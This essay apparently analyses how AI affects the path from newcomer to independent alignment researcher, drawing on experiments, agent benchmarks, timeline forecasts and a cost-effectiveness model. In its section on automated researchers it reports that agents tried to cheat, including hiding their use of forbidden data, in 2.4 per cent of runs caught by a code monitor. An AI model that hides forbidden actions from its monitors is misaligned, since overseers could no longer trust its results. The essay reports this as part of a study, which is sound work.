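Tan, Chen and Bu (2026), in *Translating AI into scientific impact*, asked who gains most from drawing on AI research. They studied 12.8 million papers outside computer science, from 360 institutions with a record in AI, and counted each paper's references to AI work. They then compared citations over the next five years, grouping papers by the first author's career age.

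They conclude that senior scholars gain more from citing any AI work, while junior scholars gain more from citing it heavily. Both statements are true of their model, but together they overstate how often juniors gain more. In the model, a paper by someone in the first five years of a career loses about 2 per cent of its citations if it cites any AI work, then gains about 5.5 per cent for every 10 percentage points of its references that are to AI. A paper by someone with 18 or more years behind them gains 1 per cent, then 4.6 per cent for every 10 points. If a tenth of the references are to AI, the junior author's paper gains about 3 per cent and the senior author's about 6. The junior author's paper gains more only when AI work makes up at least roughly 44 per cent of the references, which is unusual outside computer science.

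These differences are small, and Tan and colleagues describe them as associations. References are also weak evidence of which tools people use, since they show which literature people draw on. A newcomer to alignment cites AI research on nearly every page, so the study is more useful to a biologist deciding whether to learn machine learning than to one who has already moved into AI safety.

### What AI help does to learning

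Experiments can separate the effect of an AI assistant from differences between the people who choose to use one and those who don't. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) recruited 52 programmers to learn Trio, a Python library for running several operations at once, which none of them had used. Each had up to 35 minutes to complete two tasks. A randomly chosen half could use a chat assistant that could write the full solution. Everyone then took a quiz without AI.

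The group with the assistant scored 50 per cent on the quiz and the group without it scored 67 per cent, according to InfoQ (2026). Those with the assistant finished about two minutes sooner, but that gap could easily be due to chance. Scores differed most on questions about finding errors in code. Shen and Tamkin think this is because people without the assistant ran into more errors and had to fix them.

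InfoQ describes the participants as mostly junior engineers, but more than half had been coding for at least seven years. They were experienced programmers who were new to this library, quite like Ines, the software engineer, in the first weeks of her fellowship.

The study's design partly explains why the assistant did not save time. In a pilot with 20 people, those with the assistant were clearly faster, because those without it kept getting stuck on ordinary Python syntax. Shen and Tamkin then gave everyone syntax hints, to measure only the learning of Trio. Nobody supplies such hints in real work, so an assistant would probably save more time there than it did in the main study. The pilot's assistant users also learned less than the other participants, by an even wider margin than in the main study.

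Shen and Tamkin watched the screen recordings and sorted the assistant's users by how they worked.

| How people used the assistant | People | Average time | Average quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write all the code | 4 | 19.5 minutes | 39% |
| Asked questions at first, then handed over the coding | 4 | 22 minutes | 35% |
| Had it find and fix errors repeatedly | 4 | 31 minutes | 24% |
| Had it write code, then asked about the code | 2 | 24 minutes | 86% |
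| Asked for code and explanations together | 3 | 24 minutes | 68% |
| Asked only about concepts | 7 | 22 minutes | 65% |

The 12 people in the first three rows averaged 33 per cent, and the 12 in the last three averaged 69 per cent, about the same as people with no assistant. The people who learned least did not save time overall, taking about 24 minutes on average against 23 for the rest. But the groups are very small, and people chose their own ways of working, so those who asked good questions about concepts may simply be better learners.

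Other experiments had similar results. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) reviews controlled studies in which people repeatedly did better on a task with AI help, but their later performance without AI stayed flat or got worse. Results varied considerably with how people used the AI. According to the paper, these studies don't prove that AI is eroding skills across the economy, because the experiments are small and records of real AI use don't show what people have learned.

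Spending an hour with a programming library is very different from spending years learning to judge research ideas. A newcomer may not need to memorize Trio if an assistant can always supply the details. The result matters more when the newcomer has to catch the assistant's mistakes, as anyone running alignment experiments with AI-written code must. Catching mistakes was the skill on which the assistant's users did worst.

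### Whether agents can do the work that trains juniors

AI might also affect newcomers by doing their jobs. Junior researchers learn by running experiments on other people's ideas, and AI agents can now do much of this work. These agents are programs that use a language model to carry out long tasks on a computer.

In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) gave agents built on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 ten known problems, such as deception and flattery, each with public benchmarks. Five agents worked on each problem in parallel. Each read earlier research, proposed a training method, trained a small model for about half an hour, saw its score and tried again, for up to 48 hours. A monitor checked the code for cheating, and a method failed if it made the model noticeably worse at general tasks.

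For comparison, 28 people with an average of 2.5 years in AI safety, each of whom had written a paper on at least one of the problems, had up to eight hours to devise a method. On deception, six researchers' ideas closed an average of 20 per cent of the gap between the model's original score and a perfect one, while the agents' best methods closed 85 per cent. The agents overtook the best human ideas after about six hours on average, and starting them from a human idea did not improve their results.

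The comparison favoured the agents, as Chen and colleagues acknowledge. The human researchers submitted one-shot ideas and never saw a score, while the agents made more than 150 attempts at the deception problem in a single run. The best human idea was also far better than the average one, and according to Anthropic, the agents' best method on deception outperformed it by only 20 per cent. Chen and colleagues read the result as evidence for a division of labour, in which people choose or build the benchmarks, agents search for promising methods and people refine them.

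The agents' cost advantage is harder to dismiss. Chen and colleagues estimate that an agent costs about $4 an hour in model use and a human researcher $150. At those rates, five agents working for six hours would cost about $120, excluding training hardware, and one researcher working for eight hours would cost $1,200. *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, by Wen, Qiu and colleagues, reported an earlier experiment in which agents also outperformed human researchers at training a strong model with only a weaker model's supervision.

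All of these problems came with a score. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor et al., 2026) tested the same model, Claude Opus 4.8, on questions without one. The questions were the central ones from two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference. One paper concerned the personas that language models adopt, and the other how to detect when a model for tabular data receives data unlike its training data. The agents had six days, $3,000 of model use and their own computing budget. The human authors then graded the agents' papers as conference reviewers would.

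They rejected both, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. Apart from one software fix, the agents did all the engineering without help, including literature reviews, hundreds of experiments and repairs to broken computing environments. They went wrong in choosing what to do. Their first hypotheses resembled the human authors' own, but the agents dropped these after small, weak tests. One agent had planned about 42 hours of exploration but settled on an approach after five. When automated reviewers criticised the design, the agents added caveats and carried on. Both agents stopped with more than half of their model budget unspent.

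The human authors knew they were grading an AI and had their own answers to the same questions, so they may have been harsh. Two papers are also a small sample. Kirgis and colleagues repeated one test with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in different software and saw nearly all the same failures. They plan to test newer models, which may do better. Their forecasting record is a reason for caution. Before the experiment, they surveyed 12 collaborators, and 9 of the 11 who answered the engineering question expected the agents to get stuck on errors they could not resolve.

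Kirgis and colleagues also say they do not know how much of AI development depends on open-ended research. Companies may get a long way by improving known scores. OpenAI said in July 2026 that GPT-5.6 Sol had helped with the later training of a smaller model and saved its researchers several weeks. Kirgis and colleagues note that this claim is missing from the 81-page document OpenAI published on the model's safety and abilities. If the claim is accurate, the work was much closer to Chen's benchmarks than to a NeurIPS question.

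The same model therefore did well on work with a clear score and badly on work that required it to decide what was worth doing. The split is similar for newcomers, who can do the first kind of work within months but take years to learn the second.

### What AI changes at each milestone

AI tools will probably help new researchers produce their first output sooner. Suppose Ines spent two of the five months before her first report writing code and running experiments, and AI tools had cut this to two weeks. Her report would have come out in the middle of month 4. She would still have needed time to understand the problem and decide what her results meant, and conference review would have taken just as long. If half of MATS fellows now publish by about month 11, AI tools might bring that forward by a month or two, but nobody has measured the effect.

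A first paper will also be weaker evidence of its author's research ability. Kirgis's agents produced two complete papers in six days, and a funder who counted outputs would count both. If newcomers can produce papers like these with little understanding, time to first output will fall without anyone becoming a better researcher. Funders could respond by asking fellows to explain and defend their work without an AI assistant, roughly as Shen and Tamkin did with their quiz.

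Jobs for people who have produced a first research output may become scarcer. The technical organisations MATS interviewed mostly wanted people to run experiments on existing agendas, which is the work AI agents do best. Someone still has to check that work, since Chen and colleagues found cheating, such as attempts to hide the use of forbidden data, in 2.4 per cent of 1,601 agent runs. But one person can check many agents' work, and checking well takes the skill that beginners in the Trio experiment lost by relying on AI.

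AI could shorten the path to research independence by making it faster to test ideas. If agents did the engineering and cut the time per test from Gleave's figure of six months to two, then in five years a newcomer working alone could test 30 ideas instead of 10. A newcomer could also start choosing projects in the first month, with agents as junior staff. But people who didn't run the experiments themselves may misread the results, so 30 tests might teach them less than 10 used to.

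AI reviewers might also stand in for a mentor who can see a student only once a week. In Kirgis's test, they raised many of the same objections as the human authors. However, they listed fatal problems next to trivial ones, and the agents' own reviewer rejected every draft over fifteen rounds. Both papers were bad, so we can't tell whether that reviewer would have recognised a good one. A newcomer learns little about which ideas are promising from a reviewer that rejects them all. For now, no good evidence supports shortening the estimate of about five years to research independence, and there is some reason to think that careless use of AI could lengthen it.

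Whether AI tools help researchers produce work that others build on depends on the problem. Hao and colleagues found that papers using AI received almost twice as many citations a year as other papers, but tended to extend existing lines of research and seldom started new ones. Papers citing the same AI paper were 22 per cent less likely to cite each other, which suggests that many people used a popular result separately and fewer developed it together. If a newcomer to alignment spends a year improving a model's score on a public deception benchmark, AI agents may surpass the method before anyone adopts it.

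Newcomers have better prospects where no good benchmark exists yet. Chen and colleagues leave it to people to choose and build benchmarks, and Anthropic notes that some failures are too rare or too new for anyone to have built one. Deciding what to measure takes judgement, so most newcomers will need either research independence or a mentor who has it. With such a mentor, they can do this work early. Chen worked on the automated researchers through Anthropic's fellowship, and Anthropic has made the code public, so other groups can already use it.

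## Estimating the delay and value of a newly trained alignment researcher

A funder with one place to give might have three candidates: Ines, the software engineer; a graduate who wants to take a doctorate in alignment; and an experienced machine learning researcher who wants to change topic. They will start producing at different times and reach different levels, and some of them may leave. Adding up the value of their work year by year puts them on one scale:

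value = sum over all years of (chance of still being in the field) × (output relative to an experienced researcher) × (discount for delay) × (chance that human research still matters)

One unit is a year of work done today by an experienced alignment researcher. Suppose a newcomer has an 80 per cent chance of still being in the field in a given year and, if so, would produce half as much as an experienced researcher. If delay has cut the value of the work to 60 per cent of what it would be today, and there is a 90 per cent chance that human research still matters, that year adds 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.6 × 0.9, or about 0.22 units. Studies of scientists' careers help in estimating the first two numbers. The third is mostly a matter of judgement, and the fourth depends on forecasts that vary widely.

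### The Center for AI Safety's model and its discount rate

This sum simplifies a calculation that the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, used in 2023 to compare ways of bringing people into the field. *Cost-effectiveness of student programs for AI safety research* (2023) applies it to students. The original calculation measures research in quality-adjusted research years (QARYs). One QARY is 2,000 hours of work, done now, by a machine learning research scientist of average ability who is at peak productivity. The topic must be as relevant to safety as adversarial robustness, which means making models resist inputs designed to fool them. The calculation weights other work relative to this standard. An hour of a professor's time counts ten times as much as a scientist's, and an hour of a doctoral student's or engineer's time counts a tenth as much.

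The simplest example has ten undergraduates, each with a 2 per cent chance of becoming a research scientist. Without the programme they would work on irrelevant topics, and with it they work on relevant ones from year 2 to year 60. Each therefore adds 0.02 × 58 = 1.16 QARYs, and the ten add 11.6. The programme costs 200,000 dollars, so it produces 58 QARYs per million dollars. The full model also allows for low productivity early in a career, for people leaving AI and for the falling value of later research. These adjustments cut the estimate for undergraduate research stipends from 18,000 QARYs per million dollars to 340.

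The research discount rate is how much less a year of research is worth for each year it is delayed, and in the model it is 20 per cent. The argument for this rate is that new subfields of machine learning tend to grow exponentially, so a researcher who joins early, when there are few others, can influence the field's direction. If work on interpretability had begun a year earlier, the field might now have 20 per cent more researchers. The Center's modellers also thought 30 per cent plausible.

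If research loses 20 per cent of its value for each year it is delayed, work done eight years from now is worth 0.8⁸, or 0.168, of the same work today. One research year today is then worth about six done eight years from now (1 ÷ 0.168 = 5.96). Eight years is roughly how long a third-year undergraduate would take to finish a doctorate.

Some people think later research is worth more, because the most useful safety work needs more advanced models and better concepts than anyone has yet. If research gains 20 per cent in value each year, a year of work done eight years from now is worth about 4.3 years of work today (1.2⁸). If it instead loses 20 per cent each year, that work is worth about 0.17 years (0.8⁸). Two funders who disagreed only about this could put values on a student's work in year eight that differ by a factor of about 26.

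The modellers replied that today's language models already show forms of deception, and that benchmarks should stay useful even if future systems work differently. This suggests that current research has value, but it doesn't settle whether that value falls by 20 per cent a year or by 5. If the rate is justified by exponential growth, it should also fall as the growth slows, so a figure chosen in 2023 may be too high for a larger field.

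The modellers called their inputs "first-pass guesses" and warned that a programme's estimated impact could differ a thousandfold between two plausible views about which topics are relevant.

The model's comparison of a scientist with a doctoral student counts only the work done while each is funded, so it leaves out what the student does after graduating. Paying a very talented scientist 500,000 dollars for a year yields 84 QARYs, while paying an equally talented doctoral student 250,000 dollars over five years yields 8.7. Both have ten times the average ability and work on a topic ten times as relevant as adversarial robustness, so the scientist starts from 100, and a year's discounting accounts for most of the fall to 84. In reply to a reader, one of the modellers roughly estimated the student's figure as 100 × 0.1 for being a student × 0.5 for being halfway to peak productivity × 5 years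 × 0.5 for delay. That gives 12.5, which more exact inputs bring down. The same model expects a graduate's work to be worth about 0.67 of a scientist's, nearly seven times a student's.

### Forecasts of when human research might stop mattering

Human alignment research could stop mattering because AI systems do it better, or because people can no longer change how those systems behave. Most current forecasts are about an earlier event, the automation of AI research, and they changed sharply in November 2026.

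The main cause was METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data. Scores on Anthropic's capability index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a plausible range of 1.5 to 2.8, according to *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* (The Indian Express, 2026). METR tentatively attributed about 80 per cent of the current speed-up to AI. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) notes that the 1.9 estimate could be anywhere from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 if models from other companies are included. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check the central claim.

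Five days later, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, forecast that a "superhuman AI researcher" would probably arrive in 2027 if nobody deliberately slowed development. They define this as the point where a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI. Their methods gave dates from February 2027 to mid-2028. In August, one of them, Daniel Kokotajlo, had put the chance of this happening before 2029 at 50 per cent. Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026) had already reported in April, in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, that his median date for AI replacing a company's software engineers had moved from late 2029 to mid-2028 in three months. Forecasts that change this quickly are a poor basis for a five-year plan.

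Naam makes the sceptical case in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026). In real research work inside the companies, AI succeeds 80 per cent of the time only on tasks that would take a person about 9 minutes at Google or 16 at OpenAI. Projections from benchmarks are 33 to 41 times higher. A 33-fold gap is only about five doublings, which would take under two years at Kokotajlo's estimate of four months each. Naam's stronger point is therefore that, since June, the length of real tasks AI can complete at OpenAI has grown much more slowly than the projections.

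The philosopher Toby Ord expects a longer wait. In *Broad Timelines* (2026), published by Forethought, which researches the effects of advanced AI, he gives a median of 2038 for AI that doubles the pace of science and could take over the world if misaligned. His 80 per cent interval runs from 3 to 100 years. Wiblin reports that in August 2026, before the METR assessment, Ord's median was still 2038, though he couldn't rule out a wait of nine months.

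Converting these forecasts to yearly chances makes them comparable. If an event has probability P of happening within n years, and the chance is the same every year, the yearly chance is 1 − (1 − P)^(1/n).

| Forecast | Probability given | Equivalent yearly chance |
|---|---|---|
| Ord, March 2026 | 1 in 5 within five years | 4% |
| Kokotajlo, August 2026 | 50% before 2029 | 25% |
| Lifland and colleagues, November 2026 | more likely than not by the end of 2027 | at least 45% |

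These estimates probably overstate how soon human research will stop mattering. A company could prefer AI researchers alone to humans alone and still get better results from the two together. Someone would also need to check the AI researchers' work. Still, the table gives a usable spread of about 5, 25 and 50 per cent a year.

Combining each of these with the 20 per cent annual discount gives the share of its value that delayed work keeps. After a delay of t years, that share is 0.8^t multiplied by the chance that the window for human research is still open.

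| Yearly chance that the window closes | Value left after four months | After two years | After five years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 93% | 64% | 33% |
| 5% | 91% | 58% | 25% |
| 25% | 84% | 36% | 8% |
| 50% | 74% | 16% | 1% |

Ord calculates that a five-year project keeps about 80 per cent of its value on his forecast, compared with 25 per cent in the table, because he counts only the chance that the project finishes too late. The discount rate accounts for most of the lost value in the table's 5 per cent row, so someone with Ord's forecast has more reason to argue about that rate than about the date. Ord also says that safety work is probably more neglected now than it will be later, and that this can matter more than the risk of finishing late.

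### Staying in the field and producing

The best evidence on the chance that a researcher stays is Kwiek and Szymula's count of scientists who first published in 2010, which implies that about 9 per cent leave each year. The rate for alignment could be lower, because people who join companies and stop publishing may still be doing safety work, but it could also be higher, because many newcomers depend on short grants.

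Output relative to an experienced researcher is mostly guesswork, though some studies narrow it down.

Ines starts at 0.2 in her first year, rises to 0.5 in her fourth and stays there. Her first year is low but above zero because MATS's publication counts suggest that half of fellows publish within about 11 months, usually on a problem a mentor supplied. The limit of 0.5 is a guess based on Gleave's expectation that most people who skip the doctorate will not become research leads.

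The doctoral student starts at 0.1 and reaches 0.4 by the fifth year. The Center for AI Safety's weights would give only about 0.05 halfway through the degree, which seems too low because Larivière found that science students in Quebec helped write papers with above-average citations. After graduating, the student produces 0.8, which is generous given that Conley and Onder expected only 10 to 20 per cent of a typical economics class to build a strong publication record.

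The switcher spends perhaps half of the first year learning. The pivot penalty that Hill and colleagues measured reduces the chance of a hit by 20 to 40 per cent, so the first year is worth about 0.5 × 0.7, or roughly 0.4, of a fully productive year. Nobody has measured how quickly the penalty fades in alignment. A guess of 0.8 for the second year and 1 from the third assumes that it fades fast.

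### Three newcomers compared

Each year, 9 per cent of people leave, the value of work is discounted by 20 per cent, and there is a 5 per cent chance that the window closes, so each year's work is worth 0.91 × 0.8 × 0.95, or 0.69, of the previous year's. Counting work from the middle of each year gives the first year a weight of 0.83, the square root of 0.69. The sum covers 20 years because later work would add almost nothing at these rates.

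| Year | Weight of a full year's work | Fellow's output | Doctoral student's output | Switcher's output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.83 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.4 |
| 2 | 0.58 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.8 |
| 3 | 0.40 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 1 |
| 4 | 0.28 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 1 |
| 5 | 0.19 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 1 |
| 6 to 20 | 0.42 in total | 0.5 a year | 0.8 a year | 1 a year |
| Value of career | 2.7 | 0.94 | 0.72 | 2.1 |

The weights fall so quickly that even an experienced researcher's next 20 years are worth only 2.7 years of work done today. Ines's whole career is worth slightly less than one such year. Nearly half of the doctoral student's value comes after the fifth year, compared with less than a quarter of Ines's.

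The totals vary widely with the assumed output. Ines's total is about 0.5 if she produces half as much as in the table, and 1.5 if she starts at 0.3 and reaches 0.8 by her fourth year. The doctoral student's total is 0.4 if output is halved, and 1.2 if it starts at 0.2, reaches 0.6 by the fifth year and then matches an experienced researcher's. The switcher's total is 1.4 if progress is slow and output never passes 0.7, and 2.4 if output is reduced only in the first year, to 0.7. The switcher therefore usually comes out ahead, while the ranges for Ines and the doctoral student overlap almost completely. If Ines's output stopped growing at 0.3, she and the student would tie.

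### Which inputs change the order

The switcher ranks first under every discount rate and forecast below, which is unsurprising because they arrive with years of training that someone else funded. The order of the other two depends on how quickly work loses value.

| Discount rate | Yearly chance that the window closes | Fellow | Doctoral student | Switcher | Output a graduate needs to match the fellow |
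|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0% | 1.1 | 0.94 | 2.5 | 1.1 |
| 20% | 5% | 0.94 | 0.72 | 2.1 | 1.3 |
| 20% | 25% | 0.49 | 0.28 | 1.1 | 3.4 |
| 20% | 50% | 0.24 | 0.12 | 0.54 | 21 |
| 0% | 5% | 2.7 | 3.1 | 5.8 | 0.69 |
| Later work worth 20% more each year | 5% | 14 | 20 | 29 | 0.54 |

The last column gives the yearly output the doctoral graduate would need, from year six on, to make the two routes equal. At a 20 per cent discount and a 5 per cent chance of closing, graduates would have to be 1.3 times as productive as today's experienced researchers. A few will be, but the average graduate is unlikely to be. With no discount, they would need to be only 0.69 times as productive.

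The doctoral student is worth more than the fellow only when the discount rate and the annual chance of closing add up to less than about 11 per cent. With a 5 per cent chance of closing, that means a discount rate below about 6 per cent. The Center's 2023 model is similarly sensitive to the discount rate. Of the four programmes it compared, a university group that included doctoral students ranked first at very high discount rates and joint last at very low ones, because its members would produce research sooner than undergraduates would.

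Attrition matters less for the order. If nobody ever left, the fellow would still lead by 1.4 to 1.2 in the second row.

These comparisons are between different people, so Ines can't use them to decide whether to take a doctorate. She would need to estimate her own output on each route, and the difference between 0.5 and 0.8 after year five has the least evidence of any input. The 20 per cent rate may already reflect some worry about short timelines, which the Center's modellers thought would raise it. Adding the full chance of closing to a rate chosen partly for that reason would double-count some of the risk.

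### What the money adds

The totals count everything a person does, including work they would have done without the programme. Jacob and Lefgren's estimate for postdoctoral fellowships implies that the fellowships caused roughly a sixth of the fellows' output, and Azoulay and colleagues' estimate for the NIH doctors implies nearly two-fifths. If the same shares apply to Ines, the fellowship caused between 0.16 and 0.36 of the 0.94 years of experienced work.

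An Anthropic fellow costs about 125,000 dollars over four months, including a stipend of 3,850 dollars a week and the computing budget. The mentor also spends five hours a week, or 85 hours in total. Subtracting this 0.04 of a year leaves a net gain of 0.12 to 0.32. At the Center's 2023 price of 500,000 dollars a year, the same money would buy three months of an experienced researcher's time, or nearly 0.25. So at a 5 per cent chance of closing, training a newcomer and hiring an experienced researcher are about equally good uses of money, given how rough the inputs are.

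At 25 per cent the fellowship's net gain falls to between 0.04 and 0.15, and hiring is the better option. At 50 per cent the gain is at most 0.05, and at the low end the fellow's extra work only just makes up for the mentor's hours. The comparison assumes that a funder can find an experienced researcher who would otherwise work on something irrelevant to safety. If the only available people already work on safety, hiring them adds much less, and training compares better than it does here.

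### Whether to plan on short timelines

One argument for planning on an early date is that each person working on AI safety would matter more. If advanced AI arrives in 2027, few people will have had time to do that work, and the danger may also be greater. People who make this argument often add that switching from a short plan to a long one is easier than the reverse, because a longer wait leaves time to adjust. But a late start delays training, so a student who puts off a doctorate for three years finishes three years later.

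Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026) disputes part of this case by separating how likely a timeline is from how much good someone could do if it proved correct. It compares scenarios in which AI research is fully automated by 2027, 2035 and 2045. A later date gives researchers time to train others and to understand the problem better. It also changes the value of preventing an AI takeover. Two contributors separately estimated how well the future would go if humans kept control, and both gave the 2035 scenario a higher value than the 2027 one, by 29 and 54 per cent. On those figures, and leaving aside which date is more likely, someone should focus on 2027 only if they could reduce the risk of takeover by 30 to 50 per cent more in that scenario than in the 2035 one.

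Forethought thinks that experienced people who can do direct work immediately probably meet that condition, and that funders probably don't, because money is hard to spend well quickly. It also expects outreach to school and university students to be worth much less if automation comes in 2027. The two contributors admit they might have reached a different ranking on another day. Their adjustment is also small compared with the disagreement over the discount rate, which changes the value of year-eight work by a factor of 26.

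For mentors, the advice for experienced people conflicts with the advice for funders. In a 2027 scenario, mentors are the people who could do the most direct work, and every hour they spend on a fellow takes time away from that work. A funder who pays for more fellowships because 2035 seems likely also uses the time of mentors who may be planning for 2027.

Ord objects to choosing a date at all. Suppose a funder thinks the window is equally likely to close at 5 per cent a year or at 50 per cent. The doctoral student is worth 0.72 in the first case and 0.12 in the second, an average of 0.42. Planning on the average rate of 27.5 per cent would give only 0.26, because it understates the chance of a long wait, when most of the student's value would arise. Ines's value also rises, from 0.45 to 0.59. Accounting for uncertainty about the date therefore raises both values, and it raises the student's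 more, though not enough to overtake Ines at a 20 per cent discount.

The forecasts also depend on decisions people have yet to make. Lifland and colleagues assume no deliberate slowdown, which would make training more valuable. According to The Indian Express, Anthropic's chief executive has called for a slowdown, with support from OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI, while Nvidia's chief executive and President Trump disagreed. In a letter to the British prime minister on 30 November, the government's AI Security Institute warned that AI could greatly speed up its own development in 2027. Inc. Russia reports that the institute also acknowledged it did not know when this would happen or how large the effect would be.

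The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, who puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50 per cent, considers a plan bad if it needs more time than an early arrival would allow, or if it has no fallback when the early date passes (*Quickly, There's No Time*, 2026). A doctorate that starts in autumn 2027 fails the first criterion unless the student can do useful work in the first year. A fellowship that starts in January 2027 only just meets it, since the typical fellow would publish around December. The fellowship meets the second more easily, because a fellow can still apply for a doctorate in 2028.
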